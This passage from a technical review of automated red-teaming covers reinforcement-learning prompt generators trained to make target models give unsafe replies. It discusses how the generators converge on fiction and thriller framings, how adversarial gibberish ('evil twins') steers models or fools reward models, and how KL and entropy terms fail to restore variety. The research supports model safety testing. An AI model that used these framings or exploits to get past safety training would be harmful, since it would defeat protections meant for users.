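The form of the reward may have contributed. Perez and colleagues used the negative logarithm of the probability that a reply was inoffensive. A question with a 90% chance of drawing an offensive reply, according to the classifier, earned 2.3, and one with a 99% chance earned 4.6. Small differences in probability between effective questions thus became large differences in reward, which favours a single reliable question over several that are nearly as reliable.

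A smaller follow-up, *No Offense Taken* (2023), repeated the method with GPT-2 Large as the generator, from two starting points. From the stronger one, reinforcement learning raised the share of offensive replies from 42% to 69% and Self-BLEU from 0.51 to 0.59. From the weaker one, the share rose only from 3.7% to 4.2%, and the questions became more varied in wording, with Self-BLEU falling from 0.45 to 0.39. So few of these questions succeeded that there was little to reinforce. Two starting points are thin evidence, but the results are consistent with the view that reinforcing successful questions, rather than further training in itself, makes the questions more alike.

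### Three co-training runs

Narrowing also appears when the target model learns alongside the generator. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their generator converged on a few framings during co-training, and that methods for keeping its next-token choices spread out did not solve the problem. In the first of two preprints from 2026, Tava set out to reproduce this narrowing with open-weight models and measure it after every update.

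The prompt generator was Qwen2.5-14B and the target model was Phi-4-mini. For each update, the generator wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 test goals, and an automatic classifier marked every response as a success or a failure. The generator's reward depended only on that mark. Its instructions described no strategies and gave no examples. After every two generator updates, one update trained the target model to refuse the prompts that had worked. Each of three runs, with different random seeds, had 24 generator updates and 12 target model updates.

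Tava's measure, attack diversity retention, is the average embedding distance between prompts for the same goal, divided by its value before training. The three runs scored 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 at their final checks, so each had lost nearly two fifths of its initial spread. Meanwhile, the generators had become far more successful. Before training, the first prompt written for a goal succeeded against the original target model for at most 4% of the 26 goals set aside for evaluation. At the final checks, the success rates were 85%, 58% and 77%.

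The decline was not steady. In two of the runs, retention rose at first, reaching 1.41 after one update in the first and 1.66 after two updates in the second. An untrained generator has little success to repeat, and its early updates can lead it to new kinds of prompts before it settles. Retention in the first run later recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again, so a generator as a whole can evidently regain some spread. The irreversible loss that Lochab and colleagues describe applies to single outputs that have become too rare to sample.

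The prompts became much more alike, but the generators did not end up repeating a single text. Among prompts for the same goal, the share of near-duplicates rose from between 0% and 4.5% to between 13% and 21%, so most pairs were still below Tava's cutoff.

The share of successful prompts that presented the request as fiction or as a hypothetical case also rose, from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. The runs differed a good deal by the last update, when this strategy accounted for 79% of successes in the first run but only 32% in the third, where three other strategies each accounted for 17% to 30%. Both runs lost about the same amount of spread, so prompts can converge within each strategy even when several strategies remain in use.

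Longer prompts explain part of the measured loss. Average length nearly doubled in the first run and slightly more than doubled in the third, and in Tava's data longer prompts tended to be closer together in embedding space even before training. When Tava compared only prompts of similar length, retention rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The second run is the most informative because its prompts grew by only 16% but lost as much spread as those in the other runs.

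Tava decided before training that a loss would count only if the whole 95% confidence interval for retention lay below 0.75 while the generator remained effective. None of the three runs met this standard after round 4 or round 8, but all three met it after round 12. Tava then stopped, partly because of the budget. Stopping after a favourable measurement makes the result look more certain than it is. The runs also had no comparison without co-training, so they could not show whether the changing target model caused the loss.

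### A frozen target model and a smaller learning rate

Tava made that comparison in the second preprint, using three training arms with the same seed and set of goals. The first arm trained the generator and target model together, as before. The second froze the target model. The third trained both models together but halved the generator's learning rate. Success in the table is the share of all 208 evaluation prompts that worked against the original target model.

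| | Co-trained | Frozen target model | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Retention after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Success after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Success after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Within 12 updates, the generator that faced a frozen target model lost half its spread, while the co-trained generator lost about a tenth. By the end, both had the same spread. A target model that keeps changing apparently delays the narrowing, perhaps because it stops a successful pattern from working before the generator can settle on it, but it did not prevent the narrowing in this experiment. Each update to the target model took only about 12 optimisation steps, so more thorough updates might have a larger effect.

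The generator trained at half the learning rate also kept nearly all its variety after 12 updates, but it succeeded only 16% of the time. Tava therefore compared the arms at similar levels of success. At success rates between 40% and 50%, mean retention was 0.93 for the co-trained arm, 0.75 for the half-rate arm and 0.68 for the frozen arm. Each figure rests on between one and four checkpoints, but they suggest that the half-rate generator kept its variety mostly because it had learned less.

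Each arm was run only once, and chance alone can produce sizeable gaps. The co-trained and frozen arms had identical settings until the first update to the target model, yet after two updates their retention already differed by 0.16. The early narrowing of the frozen arm is harder to explain by chance. Four runs with an updated target model, including the three from the first study, had a mean retention of 0.76 after 12 updates, with a standard deviation of 0.09. The frozen arm was about three standard deviations below that mean. Tava fixed only the measurements over the first 12 updates in advance. The extension to 24 updates, the comparison at equal success and most of the evidence on causes are exploratory.

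### Six candidate causes

Tava considers six explanations for the loss of spread:

- The target model adapts and leaves fewer prompts that still work.
- Some prompts succeed more often than others for reasons unrelated to training.
- The reward makes successful prompts more common in the next round.
- The algorithm trains on an unrepresentative sample of the prompts.
- A few oversized updates push the generator into a narrow region.
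- The measure registers something other than variety, such as length.

The generator's prompts became less varied in the frozen arm even without adaptation, which counts against adaptation as the main cause. The evidence also counts against sampling. Each update used at most 512 prompts, drawn at random from the 1,170 to 1,490 with a nonzero advantage, but the drawn prompts were 0.98 to 1.01 times as varied as all valid prompts for the same goals.

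The average KL divergence from the original model usually stayed below 3, but oversized updates raised it to 2,562 at the second update of the frozen arm and to 979 at the eighteenth update of the co-trained arm. The half-rate arm had no such jump in its first 19 updates, but its retention fell below 0.75 by the nineteenth. Narrowing therefore doesn't require large updates, though they may have made the frozen arm narrow sooner.

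Prompt length again accounts for part of the loss. After Tava adjusted for it, final retention was 0.68 in the co-trained arm, 0.57 in the frozen arm and 0.84 in the half-rate arm. The adjustment removes about half of the loss in the half-rate arm but little of it in the frozen arm. Tava used only one sentence encoder to measure all these distances.

### Why 3-gram distance stayed level

In Tava's check on wording, the mean 3-gram distance between prompts for the same goal began at 0.95 and stayed between 0.98 and 1.04 times that value in every arm. But over the same training, mean embedding distance fell from 0.211 to 0.109 in the co-trained arm and to 0.108 in the frozen arm.

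The 3-gram measure started so near its maximum of 1 that it could hardly rise, and a shared template barely lowers it. For example, two 50-word prompts might open with the same four words and have no other phrase in common. Each contains 48 different 3-grams, and they share two of the 94 in total. Their distance is about 0.98, which is higher than the average before training. A generator can therefore reuse one framing with new words each time without visibly changing this measure. The sentence encoder places such prompts close together because they contain the same request, framed in the same way.

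N-gram overlap did detect the repetition in the questions about being invisible, probably because the repeated phrase made up much of each short question.

### A small advantage that grows

The two remaining explanations can be combined. If some kinds of prompt succeed more often, and the reward makes successful prompts more common, the generator should increasingly produce those kinds.

Successful prompts were more alike than the full set from the beginning. Tava divided the average distance among successes by the average distance among all valid prompts for the same goals. This ratio stayed between 0.70 and 0.93 in all three arms throughout training. It would be about 1 if success had nothing to do with content, because the successes would then be a random selection. Successes were also closer together in all 72 updates from the first study, but those comparisons come from only three runs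 and are not independent.

New prompts also did better when they resembled earlier successes. For each new prompt, Tava found the most similar prompt written for the same goal in the previous round. Over rounds 2 to 12, the new prompt was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if that earlier prompt had succeeded. The advantage was similar in all three arms, and updates to the target model did not measurably reduce it.

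The clearest sign of convergence was that most prompts came to begin with the same four words. In the last four rounds, the most common four-word opening began 83% to 88% of prompts in the co-trained arm, 80% to 92% in the frozen arm and 62% to 77% in the half-rate arm. Over the last six rounds of the co-trained arm, prompts with this opening had a modest advantage, succeeding 62% of the time compared with 52% for the others. The generator had almost stopped writing the others even though they still often worked.

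A ten-point difference can have this effect because the group-relative update compares each prompt's score with the group mean, which depends mostly on the majority. Suppose that 14 of 16 prompts for a goal use the common opening and that the two kinds succeed at those rates. The mean score is about 0.61 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so the average advantage is about +0.03 for the common opening and −0.18 for the alternatives. Tava recorded this pattern in the co-trained arm. Between rounds 9 and 14, prompts with the common opening had a positive average advantage of 0.07 to 0.28. From round 17 their average advantage was close to zero, while that of the alternatives was between −0.12 and −0.18 through round 21.

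Single lucky successes contributed less to the convergence than the group-relative arithmetic might suggest. In the first three updates of the earlier runs, groups with only one success supplied between 45% and 66% of all positive advantage. In the last three updates they supplied less than 8%, although the prompts had kept converging in the meantime. The early successes may have had lasting effects, but the later convergence did not depend on new ones.

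It is unclear why the common pattern succeeded more often. It may exploit a weakness in the target model, or the judge may wrongly count responses to that kind of prompt as successes. The judge was a single classifier, and nobody checked its labels by hand. The generator may also have become better at writing the pattern after producing it thousands of times, in which case training created some of the advantage that seemed to guide it.

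The evidence linking reward to repetition is also indirect. Tava did not measure whether an update raised the probability of a particular successful prompt. In the three earlier runs, a strategy's share of successful prompts correlated weakly or not at all with the growth in its share of all prompts in the next round (rank correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). Tava proposes to test the link by changing the reward, for example by adding a term that rewards differences between prompts, and checking whether retention rises at the same level of success.

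## Why optimised prompts lose coherence

The judge scores only the target model's response, so the basic objective does not reward a prompt for making sense. This matters because some senseless strings steer a language model as well as ordinary sentences do, and there are far more senseless strings than sensible ones.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's early Llama models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token strings. If about 30 tokens could sensibly come next at each point in a question, only about 6 × 10¹⁴ of these strings would be sensible questions, or fewer than one in 10³⁰. Even if only one senseless string in a trillion drew the desired response, the senseless strings that worked would outnumber all the sensible questions by more than a billion billion to one.

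Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, trace the problem to a term missing from the objective. Ordinary prompt optimisation starts with a desired answer a and looks for the prompt q that makes it most probable, which means minimising −log P(a|q). They add the probability of the prompt itself, as estimated by a language model:

$$\min_q\ \big[-\log P(a|q) - \log P(q)\big]$$

Suppose a scrambled string makes the answer certain, while a readable question gives it a probability of 0.5. The first term is 0 for the string and 0.7 for the question, so the string scores better on that term alone. If the language model gives the string a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and the question 10⁻¹⁵, the second term adds 92 to the string's total and 35 to the question's, which makes the question's total far lower and therefore better.

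### Evil twins

Senseless strings can imitate ordinary prompts closely, as Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, showed. They took 100 everyday instructions from a public dataset and had Vicuna-7B, a small chat model, write 100 responses to each. They then searched for a different string of tokens that made the same 100 responses as probable as possible. To measure how well a string p matched the original prompt p*, they compared the probabilities of the responses d₁ to dₙ:

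$$\hat{d}_{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log P(d_i|p^*) - \log P(d_i|p)\big]$$

This is an estimate of the KL divergence between the responses the two prompts produce. A value near 0 means the prompts have nearly the same effect. For comparison, GPT-4 read the same responses and guessed the prompt.

One of the instructions asked for two ways to aerate soil. GPT-4 guessed a question about aerating garden soil, which left out the number and had a divergence of 19.4. The search found a jumble of word fragments with a divergence of only 3.7, including "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", the Hungarian for "two". In the five examples that the paper prints side by side, the divergence ranges from 1.6 to 4.4 for the search's strings and from 12.9 to 19.4 for GPT-4's guesses.

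Across all 100 instructions, the string was closer to the original than GPT-4's guess 92% of the time when the search started from that guess, and 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens. The most effective strings therefore came from searches that started with a readable sentence and moved away from it.

The odd tokens contributed to the strings' effect. Replacing a single token with a marker for "unknown" generally changed the responses to these strings more than it changed the responses to the original prompts. The strings also affected models that were not used in the search. When Melamed and colleagues gave them to Gemini Pro, GPT-4 judged that 75 of the 100 responses faithfully answered the original instruction.

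GPT-4's guess is a modest standard, since a readable prompt that works better may well exist. The instructions were also harmless, so the experiment does not show how often such strings would produce a bad response. It does show that a model's response does not reliably indicate whether the prompt made sense.

### Token search and trained generators

The evil-twins experiment used one of a family of search methods that edit a string one token at a time, trying replacements and keeping those that bring the string closer to the goal. Unless the goal includes readability, nothing in the search favours neighbouring tokens that form a phrase. The evidence that this kind of search produces gibberish is strong. Nando Tezoh and colleagues also obtained gibberish, using a different model and a set of trivia questions, and the strings they print mix several alphabets with fragments of computer code.

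A trained prompt generator starts as a language model that already writes fluent text, choosing each word based on the words before it. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only prompts that the generator has written, and the generator would almost never write most senseless strings. *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (2024) tried both adjusting a prompt's token probabilities directly and fine-tuning a pretrained model to write prompts, and reports that the pretrained model's prompts were more sensible. In the experiments of Perez and colleagues, the prompts came to repeat a question about being invisible, but they were still fluent.

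Training can still move a generator away from normal writing a little at a time. If a question with a stray phrase happens to score well, the next round will contain more questions with that phrase, some of which may be even odder. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) describes a generator that often filled its 1,024-token limit, mostly by repeating itself, when its reward included no penalty for gibberish. An invented example is "Please confirm the Sunday hours. Confirm them exactly. Confirm once when exact." Each sentence is readable, but a library visitor probably wouldn't write all three.

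There is less evidence about trained generators than about token search. The evidence in *David vs. Goliath* is a comparison of prompt lengths and a sample prompt, which show that the problem occurs but not how common it is. Developers also tend to include a restraint from the start, usually the KL penalty, so few runs show what happens without one.

### Perplexity

The most common automatic measure of coherence is perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each token easy to predict from the tokens before it. For a prompt x with n tokens,

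$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\,|\,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

Suppose a model gives the four words of "is the library open" probabilities of 0.05, 0.4, 0.02 and 0.5. Their product is 0.0002, or one in 5,000, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 5,000, about 8.4. This means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among about eight equally likely words. If the scrambled version "open library the is" has a probability of one in 50 billion, its perplexity is about 470.

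Repetition lowers perplexity, because a model that has just read a sentence can easily predict another copy of it. If the library question appears five times in a row, and each word after the first copy has a probability of 0.9, the prompt's perplexity falls from 8.4 to 1.7. By this measure, the repetitive prompt looks much better than the single question.

Unusual text also gets a higher perplexity, even when it is sensible. A rare surname, a local place name or a sentence in a language that the scoring model predicts poorly will raise it. Because the value depends on the scoring model, perplexities from different models are not directly comparable.

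### Classifiers, judges and human readers

Gibberish classifiers, like the one Hong and colleagues used, can penalise unusual wording less than perplexity does, but they detect only nonsense that resembles their training examples. *GenBreak* (2025), which concerns prompts for image generators, reports that a public classifier was poor at detecting gibberish made with excess punctuation.

A general language model can also rate coherence if it is told what to look for. Nando Tezoh and colleagues had one grade grammar from 0 for malformed text to 1 for perfect English. Prompts from token search most often scored 0.4 to 0.5, although many were gibberish. Prompts from the researchers' own method mostly scored above 0.9, although examples include "was the and fought in ww1 together too?" The ratings clearly separated the methods, but the scores should not be taken literally. The judge's instructions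 also named the methods being compared, so the rating was not blind.

Learned scores become less trustworthy when another model is trained to maximise them. Reward models, for example, rate the quality of answers. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to find gibberish that leading reward models scored above meaningful answers. A generator rewarded for coherence could exploit a coherence judge's mistakes in the same way.

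Human readers can judge most directly whether a person might have written a prompt. But they are slow and expensive, and they may give prompts lower scores for the misspellings and slang that real users produce.

### Rewarding likely text

The simplest remedy is to reward prompts to which a language model assigns high probability, but in token search this helps less than one might expect. When Nando Tezoh and colleagues added the prompt's log-probability, log P(q), to the objective of a search that started from random tokens, the result was still gibberish. When the search started from a fluent question, written by a model trained to generate questions from answers, the prompts came much closer to real questions in fluency, but they made the desired answer less probable than the real questions did. A search that changes one token at a time probably can't easily turn gibberish into a sentence,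 because most of the intermediate strings are gibberish too.

In the 2023 evil-twins experiments, adding a reward for fluency led to fewer strange tokens, but the share of strings that matched the original better than GPT-4's guess fell from 92% to 81%. Removing about 15,000 tokens absent from a sample of English text made the strings look tidier but did not significantly improve the match.

The usual restraint on trained generators is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward for text that the reference model would rarely produce. With the probabilities from the perplexity example, a generator that always writes the library question has a KL divergence of log 5,000, or about 8.5, and one that always writes the scrambled version has a divergence of about 24.6. If the judge gives both texts 0.9 and β is 0.05, the penalties are 0.43 and 1.23, which leaves a reward of 0.47 for the question and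 −0.33 for the scrambled version.

The penalty does little against repetition, because the reference model also assigns high probability to the continuation of a repeated sentence. Writing the question five times instead of once adds only about 0.08 to the penalty. If the repetition raises the judge's score by more than that, training will favour it.

### ASTPrompter

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu et al., 2024) rewards likely prompts more directly. The idea comes from adaptive stress testing, which is used in autonomous driving and robotics to look for failures that are likely to happen in practice. Likely prompts are also harder to filter out, and Hardy and colleagues expect them to be more useful as training examples.

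Their generator continues an ordinary conversation from the website Reddit, after a filter has removed conversations that are already unsafe. The target model then continues the text in turn. For a conversation s, a prompt x and a response y, the reward is

$$R = \alpha\,u(y) + \zeta\,u(x,y) + \gamma\,\frac{\log p(x|s)}{|x|}$$

The function u is the probability that a text is unsafe, as estimated by the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. The first term scores the response alone, and the second scores the prompt and response together, since two harmless pieces of text can be harmful in combination. In the last term, p(x|s) is the probability that the target model would continue the conversation with this prompt, and |x| is the prompt's length in tokens. This term equals γ times the negative logarithm of the prompt's perplexity. With γ at 0.25, halving the perplexity adds about 0.17 to the reward.

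During training, the generator writes two continuations of the same conversation, and the target model responds to each. The algorithm ranks the pair by R and makes the generator more likely to write the better one. Hardy and colleagues tested the result against Llama 3.1 8B over three rounds of conversation. They report the mean logarithm of perplexity, converted here to ordinary perplexity:

| Source of the prompts | Perplexity | Unsafe responses |
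|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39 | 39.0% |
| Model fine-tuned on provocative openings | 34 | 7.4% |
| Untuned model | 21 | 2.6% |
| AdvPrompter, another trained generator | 83 | 5.7% |
| Human-written provocations | 72 | 3.0% |

ASTPrompter was by far the most successful, and its prompts were only moderately less likely than an untuned model's. According to the paper's summary, ASTPrompter's attacks succeed about five times as often and are 2.1 times as likely to occur, but these figures seem to come from different comparisons. The fivefold gain is over the fine-tuned model, whose prompts were slightly more likely than ASTPrompter's. The factor of 2.1 matches the comparison with AdvPrompter.

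Low perplexity should not be equated with good writing, because the human-written prompts have more than three times the perplexity of the untuned model's own text. Hardy and colleagues also distinguish likelihood from fluency.

They also varied γ to test the effect of giving likelihood less weight, and found that optimising for success alone raised the prompts' perplexity. This is more direct evidence of lost coherence in a trained generator than a few odd samples would be. However, the main results come from a single random seed, and the target models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the trade-off may differ for a finished chatbot.

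Within each method, however, the prompts with lower perplexity succeeded more often. Training may raise perplexity by finding particular high-perplexity prompts that work, even though most such prompts fail.

### Scoring the prompt

Developers can also include a measure of coherence directly in the reward. *GenBreak* follows Hong and colleagues in using a gibberish penalty, which subtracts a public classifier's estimate of the probability that a prompt is gibberish. If the judge gives both the polite library question and the scrambled one 0.9, and the classifier gives them gibberish probabilities of 0.02 and 0.95, a penalty with a weight of 1 reduces their rewards to 0.88 and −0.05. *RedTopic* (2025) uses the same classifier to give a positive score to prompts that are not gibberish.

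The penalty works only as well as the classifier. After prolonged training, *GenBreak*'s generator began to overuse punctuation to make its prompts more varied. The classifier often missed this, so the developers added a separate rule for symbols. Such rules are easy to add, but each covers only a known form of nonsense.

Bullwinkel and colleagues use a broader score in AdvGRPO, their co-training method. A language model, GPT-4.1, gives each prompt three marks from 0 to 10: f for faithfulness to the test goal, c for following the strategy in the generator's instructions, and h for coherence and fluency. The prompt's score is

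$$P = \frac{f\,(c+h)}{200}$$

A prompt with marks of 9, 8 and 9 scores 0.77. The score drops to 0.41 if its coherence falls to 1, and to 0.09 if its faithfulness falls to 1 instead. The formula therefore penalises straying from the goal more than incoherence. A prompt with no coherence can still score 0.5 if its other marks are perfect.

A separate rule sets P to zero if headings, numbered lists or code blocks suggest that the generator has started answering the test request instead of writing a prompt. Without this rule, a fluent answer might score well for coherence.

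The algorithm calculates separate group-relative advantages for the harm score and for P, then adds them with weights of 1 and 0.5. Normalising the scores separately keeps the one that varies more from dominating the sum. As with any group-relative score, P has no effect when every prompt in a group has the same P, whether they are all fluent or all garbled.

It is unclear how much of the generator's fluency comes from this score, because the generator also had a KL penalty (β = 0.1) and started from a model trained to follow instructions. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed three other components of their co-training method one at a time, but left the prompt score in place.

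### Varied nonsense and fluent repetition

Coherence and variety can move in opposite directions. Word salad can score as highly varied when variety is measured by n-gram overlap. A template repeated with small changes has little variety but can be perfectly coherent. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, measured how evenly tokens were distributed in strings found by token search, on a scale where 1 means every token is equally common. For a small model trained on children's stories, the optimised strings scored 0.90 and the original prompts 0.71. For Pythia-1.4B, a general language model, the scores were 0.93 and 0.80 respectively.

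Ordinary prompts score lower than optimised ones on this measure of token variety because they reuse common words such as "the". The search relied more on tokens that were rare in the training data, perhaps because the models had learned less about them and reacted to them more strongly. This increased the variety score but made the text unreadable.

AdvGRPO's generator instead converged on a few fluent framings, which almost always presented the request as part of a thriller or crime novel. One method Bullwinkel and colleagues tried against this was an entropy bonus, which rewards a more even spread of probability over the next token. The bonus was strongest when the generator was performing poorly. With a maximum weight of 0.1, the spread stayed moderate, but at 0.15 the bonus outweighed the rest of the reward and the prompts became incoherent.

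## Why a penalty alone does not restore variety

Neither the KL penalty nor an entropy bonus depends on which prompts the generator has already written, which is the main argument for adding a separate reward for variety. The KL penalty favours ordinary text, whether or not it is new. An entropy bonus favours random word choice, which a generator can achieve by repeatedly rewording one idea. The judge's score doesn't reward novelty either, so the reward seems to need a term that compares each prompt with others.

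The argument is not obvious, because the KL penalty and the entropy bonus both preserve some variety.

### The best generator under a KL penalty

For a single instruction, with r(x) again as the judge's average score for prompt x, the generator should maximise

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) - \beta\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

while its probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier ν, a standard device for handling such a constraint. At the maximum, the derivative for each prompt is zero:

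$$r(x) - \beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} + 1\Big) + \nu = 0$$

Since β and ν are the same for every prompt, rearranging gives

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best generator takes each prompt's probability under the reference model and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

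Suppose the reference model writes three types of question for the library assistant. Ordinary questions, which the assistant answers correctly, make up 90% and score 0. Questions that assume the wrong opening hours make up 6% and score 0.5. Questions about books that don't exist make up 4% and score 0.6. The formula gives these shares:

| β | Ordinary | Wrong hours | Invented books | Average score |
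|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 9% | 7% | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 34% | 62% | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0.60 |

The generator barely changes under a heavy penalty, but under a light one it writes almost nothing but questions about invented books, even though questions about opening hours score nearly as well and expose a different fault. Setting the penalty's weight, β, to 0.1 keeps a useful mixture of both kinds of question.

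GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two prompts by taking the ratio of their probabilities, which removes Z:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(x_1)}{\pi^*(x_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_2)} + \frac{r(x_1) - r(x_2)}{\beta}$$

The two successful types are equally common when the terms on the right cancel, which happens here at a β of about 0.25. At that setting, half of all prompts still fail. No β gives this generator both an even mixture and a high success rate.

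Developers usually give the penalty a small weight. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.1 for training on human preferences, and Hong and colleagues used 0.001 for their prompt generators. At 0.001, the generator that maximises the objective would be about 10⁴³ times more likely to produce a given prompt than an equally ordinary one that scores 0.1 lower, though training stops long before it reaches that ratio. Group-relative training can exaggerate small leads further. If half the attempts in a group score 0.5 and half score 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.05, and dividing by it turns the 0.1 gap in score into a gap of 2 in advantage.

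When two types have the same score, the exponential factors cancel and their ratio stays the same as in the reference model. If invented books also scored 0.5, the two successful types would keep their 60–40 split at any β. But if the reference model wrote 150 questions about opening hours for every one about an invented book, the best generator would keep that ratio too. A KL penalty can therefore preserve variety that the reference model already has, but it doesn't make a rare strategy more common relative to an equally successful one.

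*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by restating the problem. The same formula describes the generator that stays closest to the reference model while reaching a given average score, and that description does not require the generator to cover every acceptable output.

According to *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because the optimum gives every option a probability above zero. The formula does guarantee this, but the probability can be too small to help a tester much. At a β of 0.02, the ordinary questions in the example have a probability of about two in a trillion.

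Reversing the divergence, so that the penalty averages over the reference model's prompts instead of the generator's, doesn't solve the problem either. GX-Chen and colleagues show that at the optimum, each reference probability is then divided by Λ − r(x), where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest score. In the library example, a reversed penalty with β at 0.1 gives shares of 15%, 6% and 79%. With β at 0.02, invented books again make up 96%.

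### The two parts of the KL penalty

The KL divergence is the difference between two simpler quantities:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \underbrace{-\sum_x \pi(x)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}_{\text{cross-entropy}} - \underbrace{\Big(-\sum_x \pi(x)\log\pi(x)\Big)}_{\text{entropy}}$$

The cross-entropy is high when the generator writes text that is unlikely under the reference model. The entropy is high when the generator spreads its probability over many prompts. A KL penalty therefore penalises unlikely text and rewards spread, both with weight β. On its own, the penalty on unlikely text would favour a generator that writes only the reference model's most likely prompt.

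Slocum and colleagues give the two parts separate weights, α for entropy and β for cross-entropy. The optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{\beta/\alpha}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x)}{\alpha}\Big)$$

which is the ordinary KL optimum when α equals β. In the library example, keeping β at 0.1 and doubling α to 0.2 reduces the share of invented books from 62% to 51%. It also raises the share of ordinary questions, which always fail, from 3% to 12%.

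This differs from raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities for each next word separately. Slocum and colleagues asked chat models for short stories about a doctor and a relative. A model with standard training often reused the same name for the doctor. A temperature of 1.4 made the stories more varied but also produced broken words, while setting α to twice β increased variety by a similar amount with much less damage to the text. Quality still fell at high values of α, and intermediate values gave the best results. The chat models were trained on human preferences, so the results may not carry over to prompt generators.

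### Randomness in wording

Even the entropy of whole prompts is a poor guide to the number of ideas in them. If each prompt x uses one strategy s, its entropy has two sources:

$$H(x) = H(s) + H(x\,|\,s)$$

The first term measures how evenly the generator uses different strategies, and the second measures how much it varies the wording within each strategy. An entropy bonus weights the two terms equally.

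A generator that writes one leading question in 1,000 equally likely wordings has an entropy of log 1,000, or 6.9. One that uses ten strategies equally often, with a single wording for each, has an entropy of 2.3, so it receives a smaller bonus. In a 50-word prompt, raising the entropy of each word by an average of less than 0.05 increases the bonus as much as adding nine strategies. Small changes in wording are also easier to find, because they don't require the generator to discover another weakness in the target model.

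### Controls with small models

Hong and colleagues tested whether existing settings could restore variety before they credited the improvement to their novelty rewards. Their prompt generator and target model were both versions of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. The generator added a few words to the first four words of a film review, the target model continued the text, and the judge scored the continuation for toxicity. Hong and colleagues repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

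They first varied the KL weight. As the formula predicts, higher values made the prompts more varied but less successful. No value matched their full method on both measures.

Raising the generator's sampling temperature from 0.7 to as much as 2.0 improved variety but left it far below that of the full method. An entropy bonus alone slightly increased embedding distance and success, but had no effect on variety as measured by Self-BLEU.

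The weights help explain why the bonus had so little effect. Hong and colleagues set the bonus weight at 0.01 and the KL weight at 0.001, which add up to an α of 0.011 in the formula of Slocum and colleagues. With that α, a prompt that scored 0.1 higher than another would still be nearly 9,000 times more likely at the optimum. Results were broadly similar for bonus weights below 1, but at 1 the success rate fell considerably.

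Another comparison rewarded variety in the target model's responses. In tests on a model trained to follow instructions, the generator satisfied this reward by producing nearly the same question repeatedly and getting different answers. A reward meant to vary the prompts must therefore compare the prompts themselves.

Hong and colleagues conclude that methods with a memory of earlier prompts produce a wider range of prompts than methods without one. Their tests did not rule out that some combination of KL weight, temperature and entropy bonus could have worked. The generator was GPT-2, which was already old and small in 2024, and a larger model might have more strategies for randomness to bring out.

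### A comparison with larger models

In a more recent test, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter generator for 200 steps each against the target model GPT-4.1. The first had no added term. The second had the entropy bonus mentioned earlier, at the lower maximum weight of 0.1. The third used on-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO), which estimates whether each word's update will raise or lower the entropy and rescales the updates so that the two effects cancel. The standard training settings include a KL penalty, so the experiment tests what the bonus and OPEFO add to it.

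Each trained generator wrote eight prompts for every test goal, with these results:

| | No added term | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Next-token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus made word choice much more random and clearly reduced repeated wording. Embedding distance rose far less, and the success rate dropped by about ten percentage points. Part of the gain in variety may come from weaker optimisation, as with the generator that Tava trained at half the learning rate.

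The bonus applied only to the first five tokens of each prompt, where Bullwinkel and colleagues expected the generator's strategy to be set. The openings did become more varied, and the generator began to mention documentaries and training courses alongside the usual thrillers and crime novels. But when the researchers read the prompts, they found that nearly all still placed the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting, and they regarded the differences as superficial.

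OPEFO left success and the dominant framing essentially unchanged. The updates that raised entropy already nearly balanced those that lowered it, so OPEFO had little to correct. The generator could therefore settle on one framing without losing much randomness overall in its word choice.

Bullwinkel and colleagues infer that restoring variety probably requires a signal based on meaning or strategy. They did not test such a signal, and the comparison covers only one generator per method. The comparison is good evidence that these two entropy methods are not sufficient, but weaker evidence that a strategy reward would succeed.

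### Whether the training process is at fault

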